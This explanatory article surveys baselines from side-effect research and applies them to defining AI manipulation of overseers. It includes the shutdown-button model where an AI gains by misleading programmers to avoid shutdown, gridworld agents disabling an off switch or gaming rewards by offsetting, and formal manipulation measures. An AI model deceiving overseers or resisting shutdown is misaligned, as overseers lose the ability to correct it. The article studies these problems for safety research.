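# What side-effect research teaches about defining AI manipulation of overseers

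## What is a baseline, and why does a definition of manipulation need one?

In AI safety research, a baseline is the state or course of events against which researchers measure an AI's effects. The idea comes from work on side effects, which are changes an AI makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. A robot told to cross a room as fast as possible will walk into a vase in its way unless its instructions give the vase a value. In the late 2010s, several groups looked for a general way to discourage such damage without listing every object that might break. They proposed lowering the AI's score in proportion to how much it changed the world, which can only be measured against a baseline. Definitions of AI manipulation face the same problem, because many of them depend on how far a person's beliefs or decisions differ from what they would otherwise have been, and so must specify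 what "otherwise" means.

### Why influence on an overseer matters

An overseer is the human who instructs, corrects or shuts down an AI system. Overseers need this power because an AI's goal may turn out to be wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists three ways this can happen. The developer may specify the goal badly, the AI may learn a good specification badly, or people may come to want something different, possibly because of information the AI gave them.

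Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and set out what it requires. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct any further systems it builds. Anthropic, a large AI developer, now asks for something close to this in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave. A model may object strongly to a correction through legitimate channels, but it may not resist the correction by lying or sabotage, and it may not manipulate the people who oversee it.

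Manipulation belongs on these lists because correction depends on a human decision. A shutdown button protects nobody if the AI controls whether anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues showed this with a small model in which the AI acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The AI is scored by one rule if they press and another if they do not. For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the AI, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers are as likely to press as not. The AI's expected score is 6. Now suppose it can take an action that lowers the value of carrying on by 1 but misleads the programmers, so that the chance of a press falls to 10%. Its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2, or 8.3, which gives it a reason to mislead them. Raising the reward for shutdown far enough reverses the incentive. If shutting down is worth 20 instead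 of 2, the AI does better by getting itself switched off.

An AI usually can't be useful without influencing its overseer, so a definition of manipulation can't simply forbid all influence. When an AI reports a fault, summarises a test or answers a question, it changes what the overseer thinks, as the overseer wanted. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of software that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises. Its whole purpose is to change the student's beliefs. They note that some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. They object that almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that people can meaningfully consent to being influenced.

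So a definition has to say which influence counts, and that is hard even in the toy model. Soares and colleagues describe a manipulative action as one that does worse at the task than a "default" action but makes the programmers less likely to press the button. They warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an AI might take extra trouble to make sure that a program it builds is itself open to correction. That takes effort, and it may help convince the programmers that the AI is safe, which makes them less likely to press the button. This fits the description but isn't manipulation. The wording of a definition also needs care. If the AI still gains by misleading people, they argue, a penalty for manipulation gives it a reason to search for forms of influence that the definition misses.

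### The four features of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation, for both humans and machines, and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Formally, this is an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a diagram of causes and effects contains a path from the AI's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs or behaviour. A system may have such an incentive and never act on it because it lacks the data or ability, which is one reason to look at intent as well. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which the person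 is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. They would call the influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees, and coercion if she knows and does not agree.

None of these three features requires anyone to work out what the person would have believed without the AI. An evaluator can check for them by tracing a path in a diagram, studying how the system selects its actions, or finding out what the person knows. Some accounts of intent do compare the AI's action with other actions open to it, but they compare the AI's expected score, not the person's views. Several recent definitions also need no baseline for the person's beliefs, including two that classify influence by its means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly. Anthropic defines it as an attempt to influence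 beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing the influence, or expects the person to be upset on learning of it.

Harm is different because the account that Carroll and colleagues take up, from work by Richens and others, defines it by comparison. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying the definition therefore requires a baseline, a description of what would have happened without the action. One option is the person's state before the AI arrived, but people change anyway, so other researchers try to estimate the natural shift, meaning how a person's views would change without the AI's influence. "Without" needs a definition too. For a system that recommends posts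 on a social network, it could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's system, or no network at all. Carroll and colleagues describe their work as an attempt to characterise the negative side effects that pertain to people's mental states, and they note that side-effect research has already met some of these problems with baselines.

Measuring the size of manipulation also requires a baseline. Even someone who defines manipulation purely by its means will want to know how much of it took place, because a covert trick that changes nobody's mind is less worrying than one that reverses a decision to shut a system down. Two tests from 2026 use different baselines. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports odds ratios: the odds that a participant changed in some way after talking with a model, divided by the odds for participants who used flip cards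 instead. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference relative to the cards. In its health trials, participants who talked with a model that had no explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their belief than participants with the cards. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in longer conversations, has no such control condition in its judging rules. Instead, the judge identifies the user's stance at the start of the conversation and assesses only the shift from there. A conversation could therefore score high by the second method and low by the first, for instance if most people would have changed their minds after reading the cards.

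### The penalised objective

Side-effect researchers had to be more exact about this because they wanted a number that a learning system could optimise. According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), an AI needs three things to judge whether an action makes little difference. It needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do.

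The usual set-up divides time into steps. Write s₀ for the state of the world when the AI starts and sₜ for its state at step t. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that most proposals fit one formula, the penalised objective. At each step the AI receives

R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here R is the reward the designer specified, mainly for doing the task. The baseline bₜ is the state to compare with the actual state at step t. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The weight λ (zero or more) sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

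The weight on the penalty lets an AI have large effects when its task requires them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. The robot can walk around the vase with little delay, so even a modest penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. It can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the robot from making the omelette as well as from breaking the vase.

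Designers can choose d separately from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use a measure called relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder each has become for the AI to reach than it would be from the baseline. For an overseer's decision, d can be simpler. It can be the absolute difference between the chance that she decides a certain way in the actual course of events and the chance that she does so in the baseline. The difference should be absolute so that pushes in either direction count, because in the shutdown model an AI has reasons to push both ways.

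### Three baselines

Every definition below except the simplest needs a notion of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume an action that has the same effect as switching the AI off for one step. An AI that takes this action at every step follows the null policy.

The initial-state baseline compares the world with how things stood when the AI started:

bₜ = s₀

It stays fixed however long the AI runs, and anyone who took a good record at the start can apply it without predicting anything.

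The inaction baseline compares the world with how things would now stand had the AI done nothing from the start:

bₜ = the state reached from s₀ after t steps of the null policy

This baseline changes over time, because clocks run and other people go on with their business in the imagined world too. Early work by Armstrong and Levinstein described it a little differently, as the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two worlds can differ, since the mere presence of an AI may affect its surroundings. That seems likely to matter with overseers, because someone who believes that a monitoring system is running may check less carefully herself, even if the system never sends a message.

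The stepwise-inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything done before:

bₜ = the state reached from sₜ₋₁ after one step of the null policy

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. At every step, it compares the real world with an imagined one that is identical up to that step, but in which the AI then does nothing. Both worlds include the AI's earlier actions, so these don't count in the comparison. The AI receives a penalty for each action only once, when it acts, and no penalty for a step on which it does nothing.

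A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If the AI sets a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, even if it breaks soon after. The remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the AI did nothing from a given moment on. One rollout starts from the state after the action and another from the state after doing nothing, and the penalty depends on how they differ. In this example, the vase breaks only in the rollout that follows the action.

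Turner and colleagues observe that each choice of baseline assumes something about where a good arrangement of the world comes from. When the baselines are applied to an overseer's views, the initial-state baseline is the view she started with. The inaction baseline is the view she would have reached on her own, by whatever route. The stepwise baseline is her current view, including everything the AI has already contributed to it.

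### An overseer deciding whether to stop a project

An invented example shows how the three baselines can give different results. An overseer must decide on day 3 whether to stop an AI's project. When the AI starts, the chance that she will stop the project is 50%. A colleague's audit raises doubts about the project before she decides, so the chance rises to 70% by day 3 if the AI does nothing. The AI has found a real fault. If it truthfully reports the fault on day 1 and then does nothing more, the audit and the report together raise the chance to 90%. The deviation measure is the absolute difference in the chance of stopping, in percentage points.

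Under the initial-state baseline, the deviation on day 3 is 90 − 50, or 40 points. The audit caused half of that, and the AI had no part in the audit. Under the inaction baseline, the deviation is 90 − 70, or 20 points, because the audit would have happened even if the AI had done nothing.

The stepwise-inaction baseline compares delivering the report on day 1 with doing nothing that day. Since the overseer doesn't decide until day 3, both branches need an inaction rollout to that day. The rollout ends at 90% with the report and 70% without it, so the AI is penalized for the 20-point difference. On days 2 and 3 the AI does nothing, as the baseline assumes, so it receives no further penalty.

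The inaction and stepwise baselines thus both give 20 points here, but they differ in how often the penalty applies. Under the stepwise baseline, it applies once, on the day of the report. An objective that used the inaction baseline at every step would apply the 20-point penalty again each day for as long as the overseer's likely decision remained shifted.

The report in this example is true, and the overseer would presumably be glad to have it, but neither affects the arithmetic because the formula uses only the chance of stopping. A false report that she believed just as firmly would give the same 40, 20 and 20 points.

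## What went wrong with each baseline in research on side effects?

Each of the three baselines gave an AI a reason to do something its designers did not want. Researchers found most of these problems in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They are crude, but they make it easy to see what an AI does and how the scoring leads to that behavior.

### The initial-state baseline leads to interference

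If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, even changes the AI did not cause count as deviations, and the AI can raise its score by preventing them. Researchers call this interference.

Krakovna and colleagues built a test for interference set in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the AI acts, and a customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the AI can no longer reach any state of the world that contains it. So if the AI loses points for every option that has disappeared since the start, it scores higher by knocking the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating the sushi.

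The same thing happens with natural processes. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested an initial-state penalty in a larger simulated world, a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new living cells at random. The AI's task was to create or remove certain patterns, and it lost a fixed amount for any other cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners, the AI learned to destroy newly grown patterns, because that brought the grid closer to its starting state. In an otherwise empty area, such an AI would rather destroy the spawners than let them work.

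Wainwright and Eckersley used one baseline to train the AI and another to grade it. For grading, they compared the grid with the range of states it would have passed through without the AI. By that standard, an AI trained with the penalty did more damage to the randomly growing patterns than an AI trained without one. In levels where nothing moved on its own, the penalty helped somewhat, but they still judged the results quite poor.

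### The inaction baseline leads to offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the AI's reason to interfere. If the AI had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi, so an empty belt doesn't count as a deviation. This baseline causes problems when the AI's task is to change what would have happened.

Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the AI earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps. To see how the sums work, suppose that the vase would break on step 4 if nobody touched it. Suppose also that the AI loses 1 point for every step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. (The breaking time and the size of the penalty are invented.)

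If the AI lifts the vase off on step 1 and then stands still, it earns its 50 points. From step 4 to step 20 the vase is whole in reality and broken in the baseline, so the AI loses 17 points and finishes with 33. If it instead puts the vase back on step 2, the vase has lost one step of travel and breaks on step 5. Reality and the baseline then differ only on step 4, so the AI keeps the reward for saving the vase, loses 1 point, and finishes with 49, even though the vase breaks.

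An agent is offsetting when it undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline. It does this because it receives the reward once, while the penalty continues for as long as the effect lasts.

### The stepwise-inaction baseline removes both incentives but leaves harm in motion

The stepwise-inaction baseline reverses the ranking of the two plans. When the AI lifts the vase on step 1, the inaction rollouts with and without that action differ from step 4 to step 20, so the AI immediately loses 17 points. By step 2, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline. Putting it back would break it, so the rollouts would differ from step 5 to step 20 and the AI would lose another 16 points.

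| What the AI does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise-inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it off | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 17 = 33 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 17 − 16 = 17 |

Interference doesn't pay either, because changes that other people or natural processes cause appear in both branches of the comparison.

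These sums depend on how far ahead the rollouts run. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the original version by Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, so it missed anything that happened after that. The version by Krakovna and colleagues adds up the differences at every future step, giving less weight to later ones.

Even complete rollouts leave a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a door. An AI has to open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The AI can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

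Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. When the AI opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the AI loses 10 points immediately. Once the AI is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes the baseline. Leaving the door open then adds no further penalty. Closing it would save the vase but would not recover the 10 points, and if the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, the AI would lose another 10 for departing from the new baseline. The inaction baseline gives the right answer here. It compares the real outcome with one in which the AI never left the house and the vase is whole, so the AI avoids a penalty only by shutting the door.

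### What the 2018 experiments found

In 2018, before the door example appeared, Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where a box blocks the AI's way. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where the AI can never move it again, but a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the AI can still move it.

They combined each baseline with several deviation measures. The simplest, unreachability, asks how hard it would be for the AI to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 as soon as there is no way back, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability was their remedy. Write reach(x, s) for how easily the AI can get from state x to state s, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. Then

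d(sₜ, bₜ) = the average, over all states s, of max(reach(bₜ, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

A room with two vases shows the difference. It has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both are whole, the AI can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole or the state with only the second broken, so it has lost two of the four states and the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, it has lost three of the four and the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability gives 1 in both cases.

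The last measure, attainable utility, comes from Turner and colleagues. It measures the change in the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals that it might have had.

Each AI learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated every test with 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

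| Test | Initial-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise-inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | No interference | No interference |
| Vase | No offsetting | Offsetting with most measures | No offsetting |
| Box | Box in the corner with unreachability only | Box in the corner with unreachability only | Box in the corner with unreachability only |

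In the sushi world, an AI with no penalty usually left the dish alone because it gained nothing by touching it. Adding a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the initial state, made it take the dish away. A penalty based on unreachability avoided this problem only by accident. The AI could never restore the belt's exact starting arrangement, so it received the maximum penalty whatever it did and had no reason to prefer one route.

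The vase results show that the baseline is only partly responsible for offsetting. Some versions of the measures ignore distance and count only whether the AI could ever reach a state. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so versions of this kind that count only losses gave no penalty for it, and the AI had nothing to offset. Versions that also count distance mostly did produce offsetting. The AI is slightly closer to all the states with a broken vase when the vase is already broken than when it is safe, and that small difference was enough to cause offsetting. With the inaction baseline, every version that counted both gains and losses led the AI to put the vase back. This matters for overseers because a measure that counts pushes on them in both directions is of the same kind.

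In another test, the AI could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the AI disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but left it alone when they counted gains as well. But counting both also discourages the AI from making changes that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues note. They had no results for the stepwise baseline in this test because their method of computing rollouts did not work there.

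The stepwise baseline, combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, passed the sushi, vase and box tests and was recommended. None of those tests included a case like the open door.

### Some offsetting is desirable

The door example changed Krakovna's mind. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said she had once thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better because it prevented offsetting, but no longer thought it was the right choice. An AI that closes the door is offsetting, because it is undoing its own earlier action, and in this case people want it to.

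Krakovna and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. The purpose of taking the vase off the belt is to keep it unbroken, so the AI should leave that effect in place. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and nobody wants the draught. The AXRP interview adds a larger example, in which an AI builds a nuclear power station and pollutes the area. People want it to clean up the pollution but leave the power station standing.

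Neither inaction baseline distinguishes repairing a side effect from undoing the results of the task. To keep counting a delayed effect until somebody repairs it, a designer has to keep comparing the world with one in which the AI never caused it. But that comparison also rewards the AI for undoing the results of its task. The stepwise baseline stops making the comparison once the AI has acted, so it discourages the AI both from breaking the rescued vase and from closing the door.

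The 2020 proposal was to return to the inaction baseline, allow all offsetting, and use the task reward to protect the effects that people want. In the vase world, the AI would earn a reward for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. If the reward is 5 points per step and the penalty is still 1, putting the vase back would avoid 1 point of penalty per step but lose 5 points of reward. The argument is that a designer can't list everything an AI should leave alone, but should at least be able to say what the task is meant to achieve.

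This also weakens the vase experiment as evidence against the inaction baseline. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of that world, the AI repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to keep collecting the reward. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the AI could not catch up with a vase it had put back. A reward that can be exploited this way was badly designed to begin with, and she said she had become less enthusiastic about the test.

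Lindner and colleagues doubt that the task reward can do this job. A reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing its task might also be large enough to make it ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no finished state, and the AI earns points as it goes along. And if the AI keeps earning points after completing its task, it has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which is awkward for a safety method.

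The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, raised a different difficulty. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do many things with the extra years. A reward function would have to include those consequences, or the AI might gain by cancelling them. Krakovna agreed this was hard. She suggested restarting the baseline when the AI completes its task, so that the results become part of the new default, but she called the idea a bit hacky and said she did not have a good answer.

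Lindner and colleagues suggest using a diagram of causes and effects instead. The AI would have to leave alone anything that follows from reaching its goal, and could undo everything else. In the door example, the open door comes before the goal, so the AI may close it. This method requires an accurate diagram, and they say extending it to tasks without a clear goal state is an open problem. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

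### The future-tasks method

The 2020 work also gave a reason for caring about side effects. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. The future-tasks method therefore gives an AI extra reward for how well it could do other tasks after its current one. In the version Krakovna and colleagues tested, each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, so quicker tasks are worth more.

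By itself, this extra reward causes interference again. An AI rewarded for keeping its options open will take the sushi away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues used the method to define interference exactly. They consider the case where the AI earns no reward for the current task, only the extra reward for future tasks. If any course of action then scores higher than the default, such as doing nothing, the AI has an incentive to interfere.

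"Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" removes the incentive to interfere by comparing the real AI with an imaginary one that did nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real AI receives the reward only when both have finished. If the real AI needs n steps and the idle one needs m, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and m. When the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the idle AI can never complete a task that involves it, so the real AI gains nothing by rescuing the dish. The paper proves that this removes every incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events, where the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

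The experiments support this on a small scale. The learning system interfered with the sushi in every episode without the idle AI and in no episodes with it. The method also kept the box out of the corner, while an AI rewarded only for being able to return to the start did not. Krakovna and colleagues then replaced the exact calculation with an estimate from a small neural network, which is the only practical option in larger worlds. Interference fell from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. Unwanted effects were harder to prevent. In the largest puzzle, the AI still caused about one per episode, compared with three without a safeguard.

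### Chance and sensitive surroundings

The proof covers only worlds without chance, and chance makes it unclear what "would have happened" means. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room that a person enters on one occasion in ten, knocking over a vase. The AI should neither stop the person on those occasions nor break the vase on the others. Using the average over all ten as the baseline gives the wrong guidance. In that average the vase is mostly whole, so a broken vase looks like a large deviation even when the person would have broken it anyway. The researchers would rather compare each occasion with what would have happened on that same occasion. A simulation can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but they do not know how to do it in the real world.

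Lindner and colleagues lean the other way, taking up an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein for comparing how likely each outcome is under the AI's actions and under the baseline's. The argument is strongest where small disturbances grow. If moving a robot across a room eventually alters the weather, every action leads to a very different world from the one in the baseline. A heavy penalty on these differences would keep the AI from doing anything, and a light one could allow real damage along with harmless changes. The problem grows as the AI gets better at prediction, because it can foresee more of the differences.

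Comparing probabilities would make the penalty less sensitive to such accidents, but an AI that kept the person out of the room and broke the vase itself one time in ten would match the baseline's probability exactly. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method that used this comparison.

### Doing nothing can be dangerous

In the examples so far, doing nothing was harmless. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this isn't true for an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore always contains a crash, and the AI would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it too. Wainwright and Eckersley add that such an AI might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Following the road would be a better default, but it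 works only for driving, and the aim was a rule for any task.

Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline can fail in the same way. If the AI takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving, and doing nothing leads to a crash. They also criticise the rollouts for leaving out anything the AI would do after its current action. A rollout of a jump, for example, leaves out the AI's preparation for landing, so it may treat a safe jump as a fall. They suggest predicting what the AI would really do next. Experts could write a safe default for each task to use as the baseline, but this takes time and is not always possible. They regard the choice of baseline as an open problem that researchers must solve before anyone uses these methods for tasks that need continuous control.

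### What the baseline is for

The driving example reflects a disagreement about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the AI nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because the baseline is meant to filter out effects the AI did not cause. In their view, if the default ends badly, the bad outcome is not a side effect of the AI's actions.

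The second view fits the original purpose better. Choosing a safe baseline requires deciding what should happen in each situation, and side-effect researchers were trying to avoid having to specify that. But under the second view, a low penalty doesn't show that things are going well, because an AI driving a car could match its baseline exactly and still crash.

The baseline also doesn't show whether a deviation is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses more points the more waste the plant releases compared with an idle one. The AI would choose a process that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a larger amount of oxygen. The deviation measure or the task reward has to separate good deviations from bad ones.

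Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies these baselines to side effects, and the baselines have hardly changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions them only to make a similar distinction, between a baseline for measuring an AI's impact and a reference value for judging how well the AI performed.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the stepwise-inaction baseline unchanged in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. They reject the initial state because it penalises changes the AI did not cause, and the ordinary inaction baseline because it can count the same action many times. Their reasons do not address the open-door problem. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The AI earns points for reaching a goal, and in some of the gridworlds another figure is trapped in a vat.

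In one test environment, a vat stands on the AI's shortest route, and smashing it frees a trapped figure. An AI with only the task reward smashed the vat to get past, freeing the figure in 98.7% of episodes late in training. When Tong and colleagues added the side-effect penalty, the AI went around the vat, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The figure was trapped by default, so the penalty did not count leaving it there as a deviation. The rescue rate rose to 99.8% only when they added a separate reward for improving the figure's situation.

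## How does a definition of manipulation use a baseline?

Some definitions of manipulation take their baselines directly from research on side effects. The clearest case concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows each user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same problem as the vase example. The system earns reward for engagement, such as clicks, and the reward does not account for changes to the user's preferences. A system that plans far ahead can therefore earn more reward by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

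Listing every bad change in preferences is not feasible. "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" instead picks a few ways of changing that a designer has some reason to trust, called "safe shifts", and flags anything that departs far from them. The paper says that safe shifts correspond to the choice of baseline in side-effect research. One option is for the user's preferences to stay as they were at the start, which the paper calls very crude. The other is the natural shift, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the content there is. No such user exists, so the paper approximates the natural shift with a system that recommends items at random.

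Their deviation measure is the value of the items the user chose under her current preferences, minus the value those items would have had under the baseline preferences. If she watches a video worth 8 to her now that would have been worth 3 under the baseline, the deviation grows by 5. A change in her preferences adds nothing if it doesn't affect how she values the items she picks.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to AI systems in general. They argue that anyone who says an AI influenced someone must answer the question "relative to what?", and they answer it with the inaction baseline. They model a person as having a reward function, a rule by which she rates what the AI does, which can change with her preferences, beliefs or mood. They then ask how likely each possible sequence of reward functions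 would be if the AI always did nothing. The AI influences her if its behaviour changes any of those probabilities. This is a yes-or-no test with no deviation measure, so a slight nudge and a complete conversion both count as influence.

They define incentives in the same way. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. This definition needs a baseline, unlike the older one, which depends only on whether a causal diagram contains a path.

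### Harms's measure of manipulation

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a formal measure of manipulation in 2024 as part of a proposal to build AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. The measure combines two things an AI might do to its overseer: reduce her power and change her values.

In Harms's sense, a person has power over part of the world if her actions tend to make it turn out as she would like. He measures this by how much better the expected result is, judged by her actual values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on values picked at random. His example is a queen who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time. On average, her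 meal is worth 44.5 to her. If she ordered according to random values, each dish would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3, so her power is about 31.

Servants who never got an order wrong would raise her power to about 57. If they instead read her body language and brought her favourite, pizza, every day whatever she ordered, her power would fall to zero because her orders would have no effect.

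Empowerment is the change in power that an AI brings about. Write π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the null policy:

empowerment(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π₀

Rewarding empowerment alone would not discourage brainwashing, because an AI could give the overseer more power while replacing her values. Harms therefore adds a term for changes in values:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)) − 1

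V stands for the overseer's values, and P(V|π) is the probability of each possible set of values if the AI follows π. The function sim measures how similar two such distributions are, from 1 if they are identical down towards 0 as their overlap disappears. The numerator includes only losses of power, not gains. If the overseer loses no power and her values are distributed as they would have been anyway, the score is 1/1 − 1, or 0. Harms multiplies the two parts because he saw no obvious exchange rate between units of power and units of value change.

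His score for corrigibility uses the same ingredients:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀))

Both formulas use the inaction baseline twice, once for the overseer's power and once for her values. A designer who applies them must predict what the overseer could achieve and what she would want if the AI did nothing.

### Scoring the overseer example

Take the overseer who must decide whether to stop a project, and treat "wants the project stopped" and "wants it continued" as the two possible states of her values. Without the AI, the chances on day 3 are 70% and 30%. After the AI's report, they are 90% and 10%. For sim, Harms suggests e raised to the power of −KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that the report does not reduce her power. Then

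KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

sim = e^(−0.116) ≈ 0.89

manipulation = 1/0.89 − 1 ≈ 0.12

If the AI also cost her 0.2 units of power, the score would be 1.2/0.89 − 1, or about 0.35.

The score gives more weight to changes close to certainty, so it is not proportional to the shift in percentage points. Lowering the chance from 70% to 50%, also a shift of 20 points, gives 0.09. Raising it from 70% to 99%, a shift of 29 points, gives 0.36.

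Like the plain difference in percentage points, the score does not depend on whether the report is true. A false report of a fault also scores 0.12 if the overseer believes it just as firmly and it leaves her with the same power.

One can object that a lie does reduce her power. Whether it does depends on what goes into V. Suppose she values a safe project throughout, and the report changes only her belief about whether this one is safe. Then the similarity is 1 for both the truth and the lie, so only the power term can distinguish them. The lie leads her to stop a sound project, which serves her values badly, so her power falls. The true report helps her get what she wants. If V is set up this way, the measure gives the right answer, but someone first has to decide which of her attitudes are values and which are beliefs. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list the difficulty of drawing that boundary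 among the obstacles to defining manipulation.

Harms called his formula "assuredly wrong" and warned that its value term would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, since such talk can change what people care about. He used it because he knew of nothing better and thought it would do for toy problems. He thought training a powerful AI on it would be a grave mistake, and he put more trust in carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. In 2025, after finding that the formula's power term could reward an AI for ruining the world, he said the formula should survive only as a cautionary tale. That flaw lies in how he measured power, so it does not show whether the baseline for values is a good one. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested Harms's approach in practice.

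### The main definitions and their baselines

Some other definitions compare what a person wants, and others compare how well things turn out for her. The simplest comes from Zhu and colleagues, who, according to Carroll and colleagues (2023), treat any significant change in preference as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a test they call unambiguous desirability. It allows an AI to influence someone if the AI's policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function that person might come to have. The baseline here is the outcome of inaction.

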